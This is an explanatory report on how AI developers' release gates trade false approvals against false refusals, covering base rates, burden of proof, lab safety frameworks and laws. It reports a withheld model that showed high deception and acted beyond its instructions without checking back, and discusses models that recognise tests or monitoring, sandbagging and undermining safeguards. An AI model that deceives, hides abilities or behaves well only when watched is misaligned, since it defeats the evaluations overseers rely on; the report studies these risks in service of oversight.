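# Who sets the error rate in AI release decisions and how it should be chosen

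## The two ways a release decision can be wrong

Before a company releases a new AI model, it tests the model for dangerous behaviour, and someone decides whether the results are good enough. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes such safety evaluations and that regulators have begun to base their oversight on them. Testers try a limited number of prompts under conditions that differ somewhat from real use, so decisions based on these evaluations will sometimes be wrong. How often they are wrong, and in which direction, is partly a matter of choice. Drug regulators, factory inspectors and safety engineers made that choice in their own fields long before AI developers had to.

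The *release gate* is the point where a developer applies tests and rules to decide whether a model can be released. Suppose the developer has written down a safety requirement, and a model counts as safe if it meets that requirement and unsafe otherwise. A *false approval* is a decision to release an unsafe model, and a *false refusal* is a decision to hold back a safe one.

Each mistake has a rate. The *false-approval rate*, α, is the probability that the gate approves a model, given that the model is unsafe. "The error rate", used alone, means α. The *false-refusal rate*, β, is the probability that the gate refuses a model, given that the model is safe. Both rates are conditional on whether the model is actually safe, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. So α describes the gate, though people often misread it as the chance that a model now on the market is unsafe.

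### From the error rate to the share of approvals that are wrong

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are unsafe. Let α, the chance of approving an unsafe model, be 5%, a figure familiar from drug trials, and let β, the chance of rejecting a safe one, be 20%. On average, the gate approves 0.5 of the 10 unsafe models and 72 of the 90 safe ones, so about 0.7% of its approvals (0.5 of 72.5) are wrong.

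That last figure is the *wrong share of approvals*: the probability that a model is unsafe, given that the gate approved it. It depends on α and β and also on the *base rate*, the share of models reaching the gate that are unsafe. Writing b for the base rate, the wrong share is αb / (αb + (1 − β)(1 − b)). The same gate gives very different results as b changes:

| Unsafe models among 100 | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Wrong share of approvals |
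|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 72 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 40 | 5.9% |
| 80 | 4.0 | 16 | 20% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 8 | 36% |

The last two rows are well known in medicine. In *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, Arjas and Gasbarra (2026) work through trials with the same two error rates and find that 20% of positive reports are false if one treatment in five works, and 36% if one in ten does. They conclude that regulators should limit the wrong share directly and drop the conventional error rate. But calculating the wrong share requires a base rate, and a developer that releases a few large models a year doesn't have a pool of 100 from which to count one. For a single model, the base rate is a prior probability, somebody's judgement of how likely the model was to be unsafe before the tests began, and honest people who agree on α can still disagree about it.

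A small α may be far from enough when unsafe candidates are common. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) considers a developer screening many versions of a model from one training run, with 100 flawed candidates for every good one. For 99% of the approved versions to be good, a good candidate must be about 10,000 times as likely to be approved as a flawed one.

Refusing more safe models can also leave the public with a worse mix of models. In the first row, the gate refuses 20% of safe models. If it refused 80% instead, with α still at 5%, it would approve 18 safe models and the same 0.5 unsafe ones, and the share of approvals that are wrong would rise from 0.7% to 2.7%.

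### Why "Type I" and "Type II" change places

Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors. A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. A false approval is therefore a Type I error if the null hypothesis is "this model is unsafe" and a Type II error if it is "this model is safe".

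Jerzy Neyman, who built the theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson in the 1930s, intended the choice of null hypothesis to depend on the tester's priorities. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Neyman explains that the tester first judges which mistake is more important to avoid, calls it the error of the first kind, and picks the null hypothesis to match. His example is a chemical, meant for food or cosmetics, that may cause cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid a wrong verdict of "carcinogenic" and so may test the hypothesis that the chemical is harmless. The customer, using the same data from mice, tests the hypothesis that it causes cancer, which swaps the errors of the first and second kind.

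Writers on AI testing don't agree on which error to call Type I. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, so certifying an unsafe model is a Type I error. Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable, so the same mistake is a Type II error. Pollanen also uses Type II for a bad model that passes a test. The term "false positive" is ambiguous too. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) applies it to a gate that blocks a safe system, but someone who thinks of a pass as the positive result would take it to mean a gate that passes an unsafe one.

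The meanings of α and β also vary between sources. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines α in factory inspection as the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality, which this report calls β. Neyman uses β for the probability of *avoiding* the second kind of error. "False approval" and "false refusal" mean the same thing whatever the null hypothesis, so the following sections use those names instead of "type I" and "type II".

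### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The *tolerable harm rate*, a third percentage often confused with the other two, is how often a released model may cause a given harm and still count as safe. It is part of the safety requirement, and someone has to set it before α means anything, because α concerns unsafe models and the tolerable harm rate determines which models are unsafe.

The sentence "We accept a risk of no more than 1% that a released model will help a user build a weapon" could mean three things in a release policy. It could set a tolerable harm rate, so that a model may give such help in at most one of every 100 conversations in which a user asks for it. It could set α, so that a model over the limit passes the tests at most one time in 100. Or it could set the wrong share, so that at most one in 100 released models is over the limit. A company can keep the promise in one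 sense and break it in another. For example, if α is 1%, β is 20% and the base rate is 90%, about 10% of approvals are wrong.

The same mix-up is easy to make when reading the technical literature. Feng and colleagues use α for the tolerable failure rate, which they set at 25% in one illustration, and ζ for the probability of certifying a model that exceeds it, which they set at 5%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying the settings of a safety filter, uses α for the tolerated risk and δ for the probability of a wrong certificate. A reader who looks for α in either paper, expecting the probability of a wrong certificate, will find the tolerated level of failure or risk instead.

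Sometimes two of the quantities even have the same value. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, study software that lands a simulated aircraft. They require the software to land safely at least 95% of the time, and they approve it only when they are at least 95% sure that it does. The first 95% sets a tolerable harm rate of 5%, and the second sets how strong the evidence must be. Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 give the same observed success rate, but under the uniform prior that Jiang and Yang use, the first record makes it only 43% probable that the software meets the requirement, and the second more than 99.9%. Their "false-approval risk" is the probability, given the test record, that the software falls short of the requirement, so it is related to the wrong share and is not α.

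It is not hard to report a frequency and an error level separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) looks for new types of behaviour in a sample of about 700,000 and reports both a frequency of 0.00286% and an error level of 5%.

### A gate that nobody designed still has an error rate

Suppose a developer tolerates harmful answers to at most 1% of a certain kind of prompt. It runs 100 such prompts and approves the model if none of the answers is harmful. If the prompts are independent, a model that answers harmfully exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of passing. That is the error rate for a model at the limit. Although nobody in the company chose an α, the company accepted this error rate when it settled on 100 prompts.

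A much worse model is much less likely to pass. One that answers harmfully 5% of the time would pass this gate in about 0.6% of attempts. Strictly, then, α has a different value for each degree of unsafety. Quality inspectors show this relationship with the *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true share of defects. The cautious single figure to quote is the value at the limit, because a model only just bad enough to count as unsafe is the hardest to catch. A committee that decides by reading reports has such a curve too, since it would let through some fraction of unsafe models, but nobody can calculate that curve from a formula.

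With the evidence fixed, a developer can lower α only by making the pass mark stricter, which means refusing more safe models. The rule of no harmful answers in 100 refuses a safe model with a harm rate of 0.1% about 10% of the time. Allowing one harmful answer lowers β to about 0.5% but raises α to 74%. A gate that refuses every model has an α of zero, but nobody wants such a gate. Neyman warned about tests close to that limit, calling an experiment "not worth performing" if the chance of the worse error is 1% and the chance of detecting that the null hypothesis is false is only 2%. A release gate with those numbers and a null hypothesis of "unsafe" would refuse 98% of safe models.

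Pollanen's calculations show the same tradeoff for a gate made of 20 tests that tend to err together. Raising the pass mark from 14 tests to all 20 cuts the approval rate for flawed models from 6.6% to 0.09%, but it also cuts the rate for good models from 98% to 56%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on a rule for when an AI system should give an answer and when it should abstain. With the permitted error level at 20%, the rule released answers on 99% of the tasks the system could do and 6.7% of those it could not. At 10%, it released no answers on the tasks the system could not do, but releases on those it could do fell to 77%.

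Better evidence can lower both error rates at once. If the developer in the example runs 1,000 prompts and allows up to four harmful answers, α at the limit falls to about 3% and β for the safer model to about 0.4%. Besides running more prompts, a developer can use tests that better separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur compares two attack campaigns, each of which draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. The first also succeeds against 90% of safe models, so its failure on a given model is no evidence of safety. Because the second succeeds against only 10% of safe models, one failure is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer, on a benchmark where unsafe models answer harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and safe models once in 2,000.

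### The burden of proof

Tests often end without a clear answer, and someone must still decide whether to release the model or hold it back. The *burden of proof* determines whether the model is then presumed unsafe until shown safe, or safe until shown unsafe.

Suppose the tolerable harm rate is still 1% and the developer runs only 20 prompts, all with harmless answers. A model right at the limit would produce this result 82% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe. Under "safe until shown unsafe", the developer releases the model anyway. Under "unsafe until shown safe", with α capped at 5%, the developer has to hold the model and keep testing, because getting under the cap takes 299 harmless answers in a row.

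Under the second rule, the less a developer tests, the more likely it is to approve a model that exceeds the harm limit. Suppose the developer refuses a model only when the evidence of excessive harm meets the usual 5% standard. With 20 prompts, refusal requires at least two harmful answers, so a model with a harm rate of 5%, five times the limit, would be released about 74% of the time. With 200 prompts, it would be released 6% of the time. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, makes the same criticism of toxicology, where researchers commonly start from the hypothesis of no harm: the smaller the study, the more likely it is to end in a claim of safety. The 5% standard in such a study limits false alarms, but the rate of false approvals depends on the sample size.

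The underlying mistake is to conclude that there is no harm because a test found none. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how harmful behaviour arises inside language models, avoids this by setting in advance a range of effects too small to matter. It claims an effect is absent only if the whole 95% interval lies within that range. Even then, it claims only that any effect is within the range, not that it is zero.

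The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has switched the burden of proof in its tests of whether wastewater harms aquatic life. The traditional analysis took "the effluent is not toxic" as its null hypothesis. Under the method in EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010), effluent is presumed toxic until the data show otherwise. Hothorn praised the change because it directly limits the error that matters more. A conference paper on behalf of dischargers, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False Permit Violations*, objected that clean dischargers would fail more often. Those with poor data may well fail more often, but they can collect better data, and *It is time for changes in the analysis of whole effluent toxicity data* counts it as an advantage that the method gives permit holders a reason to do so. An AI developer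 under the same rule would have the same reason to test more.

Some procedures allow a third verdict besides approve and reject, which is to continue testing. Jiang and Yang use one, and two of their 12 landing controllers were still undecided after the full 100 simulated landings. A release gate with this third verdict still needs a default, because users either have the model while testing continues or they don't.

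A release gate can have the right default and still be lenient. A developer can adopt "unsafe until shown safe" and set α at 40%, which gives an unsafe model up to a 40% chance of passing. The burden of proof determines which mistake's rate is limited. How low to set that limit is a separate decision that depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

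## Finding the error rate implied by a developer's safety framework

Most large AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy that describes how the company will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The titles vary ("responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework"), and California and the European Union now have laws that refer to these documents. A framework is the nearest thing to a written rule for a developer's release gate, so it is the natural place to look for the error rate that the developer accepts. The rate does not appear there as a number, and a reader has to work towards it by asking six questions:

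1. What event does the developer want to prevent, and how bad must it be to count?
2. What test should reveal whether a model could cause it?
3. What result counts as a pass?
4. What happens if the result is unclear?
5. Who makes the decision?
6. Who can overrule that person?

If the test and the pass mark are numbers, the error rate α can be calculated from them, as it was for the gate that allowed no harmful answers in 100 prompts. If the pass mark is a word such as "acceptable", α depends on how particular people apply it, so it matters who those people are and who can overrule them.

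### OpenAI's two pass marks

OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The policy is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each, it describes two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful" help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention.

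OpenAI can release a model that crosses the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The release decision therefore depends on two judgements, whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards contain it, and either can be wrong. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and reviewers wrongly accept inadequate safeguards 10% of the time. A model with the ability and inadequate safeguards would then be released 28% of the time. In 20% of cases the tests would miss the ability, and in another 8% they would detect it but reviewers would accept the safeguards. These figures are invented, and OpenAI gives no real ones in the framework. OpenAI can also change its standard for release. Fortune (2025) reported that under this version of the framework OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had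 already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet this threshold but not the one for "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*. So anyone who asks how often OpenAI approves unsafe models has to say which definition of unsafe they mean.

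The governance framework also uses different wording for the release standard. OpenAI may release a model if the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI estimates both the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't say what probability would be too high. In both documents, OpenAI gives numbers for how large a harm must be but describes its acceptable likelihood only in words.

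### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as chair. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, the committee can require changes, including halting a release.

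The Safety Advisory Group advises on the evidence, while the executives who make the decision also answer for the company's revenue. It therefore matters whether the committee ever uses its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

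Two delays are evidence that the committee doesn't approve models automatically, but α can't be calculated from a count of refusals. A gate that refuses one model in ten could be making no errors, if one in ten of the company's models is unsafe. It would also refuse one in ten if half the models were unsafe and it approved 80% of those and every safe one.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

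Neither behaviour belongs to the three tracked categories of the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework lists deception among its research categories, areas that OpenAI thinks need more study before it can measure them rigorously. Deception also appears in the governance framework's risk tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. So the company held back Astra for missing a standard that neither framework defines in measurable form. The decision suggests that OpenAI was cautious, since it acted on evidence that its thresholds didn't cover. But outsiders can't tell how far short of the standard Astra fell, or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard to the next model.

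### Safety cases and release reviews

On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case. The company called this an "aspirational north star", conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

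If OpenAI follows through, it will have to argue that a model is "acceptably safe" before continuing to train it and again before releasing it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a cautious reader would want, but it doesn't settle the error rate, because "acceptably safe" is no more precise than "acceptable levels". Reviewers may still accept the argument when the model is unsafe. A company could estimate how often that happens by mixing deliberately flawed safety cases in with the real ones and counting how many its reviewers accept.

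OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. It describes three stages in a model's life, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI first trains and tests the model in isolation, then lets its own staff use it for real work, then releases it to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

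Before its staff use a new model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past coding sessions to see how the new model would behave in them. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. It also reviews the monitoring alerts from staff use.

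Staff use before the public release can lower α for that release. If 20% of unsafe models pass the first review and staff use exposes half of those, only 10% of unsafe models are left for the final review to catch. But a mistake at the first review can do harm before the public release, because during staff use the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. It is also unclear who signs off on the decisions. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage and that the board committee oversees them, so it is not clear which decisions the group sees.

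### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has changed its pass mark more than OpenAI has. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Those measures were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 2.2, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy.

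In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The ASLs are now in an appendix, and much of the policy sets rules for the contents, publication, redaction and outside review of *risk reports*.

The error rate is harder to infer from a risk report than from a list of required safeguards. An outsider can ask whether each listed safeguard is in place, but has to judge whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion, and the conclusion may be a single adjective. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be "low", and the evaluation group METR later reviewed that judgement. External review is valuable because it gives somebody outside the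 company a chance to object. But one person may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, so a reviewer and a company can agree on the word while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of 10,000.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case and must reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level before release. Corporate governance bodies judge whether the case is adequate, but the framework doesn't specify which person signs.

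None of these pass marks ("sufficiently minimize", "acceptable", "low") comes with a probability. The developers have been clearer about what should follow a failure. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three developers' policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are insufficient. The strength of that commitment depends on how "insufficient" is defined.

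### What "we could not rule it out" does to the error rate

The frameworks are most informative about unclear results, because developers have had to deal with such results in public. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. It did so because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give dangerous help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could.

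OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI now writes in its governance framework that it has done this whenever it was "unable to rule out" that a model had reached a new threshold.

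This choice can change α a great deal even if the tests stay the same. Suppose a developer measures a dangerous ability on a scale, and the measurement error follows a normal distribution with a known standard error. The table compares three rules for when to apply the stronger safeguards, each using the common 5% standard where it needs one. The middle column shows how often each rule fails to apply the safeguards to a model exactly at the threshold, and the last column shows how often it applies them to a model one standard error below the threshold, which doesn't need them.

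| Apply stronger safeguards if | Dangerous model missed | Harmless model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| the score shows that the model is over the threshold | 95% | 0.4% |
| the score is at or above the threshold | 50% | 16% |
| the score does not rule out that the model is over the threshold | 5% | 74% |

The first rule corresponds to "safe until shown unsafe" and the last to "unsafe until shown safe". A developer that moves from the first to the last cuts its miss rate at the threshold from 95% to 5% with the same data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a confidence level to "rule out" in these decisions, so the real rates are unknown, but such a move clearly lowers the miss rate.

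The 5% figure assumes that the tests measure the ability correctly on average, and they probably don't. After a model's release, users keep finding better ways to draw out what it can do, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on the model's abilities. If the tests underestimate the ability by one standard error, the cautious rule misses 26% of models at the threshold instead of 5%. A safety margin can correct for this only if it is as large as the bias, and OpenAI doesn't say how large its margins are.

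The precaution also affects only one of the gate's two judgements. In the earlier example, treating every model as dangerous removes the 20% chance of missing the ability but leaves the 10% chance that reviewers accept inadequate safeguards. The share of unsafe models that get through, α, therefore falls from 28% to 10%.

Anthropic and OpenAI released these products, so restricting a safe model did less harm than refusing to release it would have. The harm falls on users with legitimate purposes, such as a biologist whose question gets blocked, and would not appear in a table of safe models that were refused release.

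By the end of 2025, OpenAI had made the assumption more general. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg Government news item, that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. If a developer assumes that every new model is over the High threshold, its test for that threshold no longer contributes to α. The error rate then depends on how well the developer judges its safeguards and whether it notices when a model reaches the next threshold.

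On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have" a Critical level of cyber ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required its strictest security for work involving Astra before it had settled the question. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A developer that had waited for proof would have spent those weeks training and testing a Critical model under weaker protection. The precaution was right in this case, though one case can't establish how often such precautions are necessary.

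OpenAI applies the same default to alerts from its monitoring system. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more usable than anything OpenAI has published about release, because it contains a deadline, a standard of proof and a default action.

The Astra episode also exposed a gap in the *Preparedness Framework*. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI had committed to halt further development until it had *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework left that standard to be written later, so OpenAI was still defining stricter security requirements in the summer of 2026, when it already had a model that might need them. A standard written at that point is more exposed to commercial pressure than one written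 a year earlier, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most thorough comparison of these documents. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, 780 pairs in all, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can find the specific judgments they disagree with.

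Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores for defining a *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept, bear most directly on the error rate. Stelling and colleagues think a company should express this tolerance as a probability and a severity, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining one. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

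The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among its peers. It would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, so companies have good examples to copy there. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, it would score only 28%. A company that wants to state a numerical limit will therefore find few examples to copy from other AI developers.

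Even the governance scores were poor, with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the industry therefore had no clear answer to questions five and six on the list above.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores cover what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy. They depend more on whether a commitment is present than on its quality, and they involve judgement. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's documents of autumn 2026. Even a perfect score on risk tolerance would not provide an error rate, because a company could state the largest risk it accepts without stating how often its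 tests would pass a model above that limit.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued in 2025 that the frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. A developer with such a framework keeps building more capable models until a test indicates danger. This is sensible only if the developer has good reason to believe that the test will detect the danger in time and that the safeguards will then work.

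The required confidence is so high because small chances of failure add up. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe with each release accepts a total chance of almost 10% over ten releases. Now suppose that a release is safe only if the tests reveal the dangerous ability, the safeguards withstand attack, and the company reacts in time if the safeguards fail. If each is 95% likely, the chance that something goes wrong is 14%.

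The developers describe the same three protections differently. OpenAI describes its approach as layers, any one of which may stop the harm if another fails, according to 日本時事新聞. A catastrophe would then require all three protections to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is 5% × 5% × 5%, or about one in 8,000. The same 5% estimates therefore give a 14% chance of catastrophe if any one failure is enough to cause it, or roughly 0.01% if all three protections must fail.

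Much of the disagreement is about whether the layers are independent. For an ordinary misuse risk they may be close to it, since a weak filter doesn't stop investigators from noticing a suspicious account afterwards. Independence is less plausible, and MIRI's argument is strongest, when the danger is the model itself. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it could also behave well whenever it detects monitoring, so one ability would defeat two layers. OpenAI lists both possibilities among its research categories, as "sandbagging" and "undermining safeguards", which suggests that it takes the problem seriously but can't yet measure it rigorously.

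Developers have responded to demands for a number through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its papers on thresholds, the Forum argues that estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic harm are too unreliable to serve as numerical limits. It considers capability thresholds more practical because a developer can at least test whether a model can do a specified task.

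The Forum's objection holds for the most ambitious estimates. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate that a release carries a 0.1% chance of one, and a falsely precise number could make a bad decision look rigorous. But the objection doesn't apply to α, which measures how often a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, not how likely an attack is. A developer can train models to have a particular ability and conceal it, run its own tests on them, and count how many get past. If the tests caught all 60 of 60 such models, the developer could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of models of that kind. The tests might still miss models that hide an ability in some other way, so the figure would be partial, but it would be far more informative than the word "sufficiently".

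The reply is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI already does. The company estimates the probability of harm in three areas and considers these estimates when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If they are good enough to inform the decision, OpenAI could publish them, with wide ranges if necessary, alongside the level at which it would have refused. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, reflected in the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to examine. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice if the company relaxed its tolerance, since the policy can keep the word "acceptable" while people at the company become willing to accept more risk.

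## What laws and governments specify, and who should decide

A law could set the numerical limit on acceptable risk that developers leave out of their frameworks. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation publish such limits, but no government has published one for advanced AI. The European Union, California and New York let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The US federal government has a threshold for one kind of dangerous ability but keeps it secret.

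| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who judges whether a model meets it | Published error rate or confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, in advance | The developer, with the EU's AI Office assessing compliance | None, but a safety margin of unspecified size |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency, for cyber ability only | The same director | None |

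### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. The duty applies to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that covered every frontier model when AI Frontiers published *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter.

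Each company that signs the chapter writes a framework that sets out and justifies its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. The criteria include a series of risk tiers, and the company describes the safeguards it would need at each one. The company itself then compares its model with these criteria and, under Commitment 4 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), uses the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

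The main constraint is timing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the tiers must be measurable and fixed beforehand, so that a developer can't loosen its tolerance when a release decision comes up. This helps, but a developer can still revise its framework between releases if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. At least there is then a record of the relaxed criterion, whereas a company can privately reinterpret the word "acceptable" without leaving one.

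The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and assesses whether the developer has complied with the AI Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model. Europe therefore has an outside authority that can overrule a developer, but it has no numerical standard for judging the developer's criteria.

The closest thing to an error rate in the Code is its safety margin, the room for error a developer must leave when comparing a model with its tiers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the margin must allow for gaps in the evaluations and for the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards.

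A developer that requires a margin, approving a model only if it scores at least m standard errors below the limit, implicitly sets an α. If measurement error is normally distributed, as in the earlier example, a model exactly at the limit passes with probability Φ(−m), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the tests underestimate the model's ability by d standard errors, that probability rises to Φ(d − m).

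| Margin, in standard errors | α at the limit, tests accurate on average | α at the limit, tests one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% |

A developer that reported its margin, measurement error and best guess at the bias would in effect be reporting its α. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin. One company could choose a margin of 1 standard error and another a margin of 2.33, and both could claim to comply, although the first would approve a model at the limit 16 times as often.

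The Code leans towards caution on the burden of proof. Its recitals, which guide how to read the commitments, invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. They also call for developers to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Nobody has attached a confidence level to "conclusively" or to the developers' own "rule out".

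### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It gives figures for how severe the harm must be, but specifies how likely it must be only with the word "material". OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures for severity.

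A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives the state little power over a developer that has a lax framework but describes it honestly and follows it.

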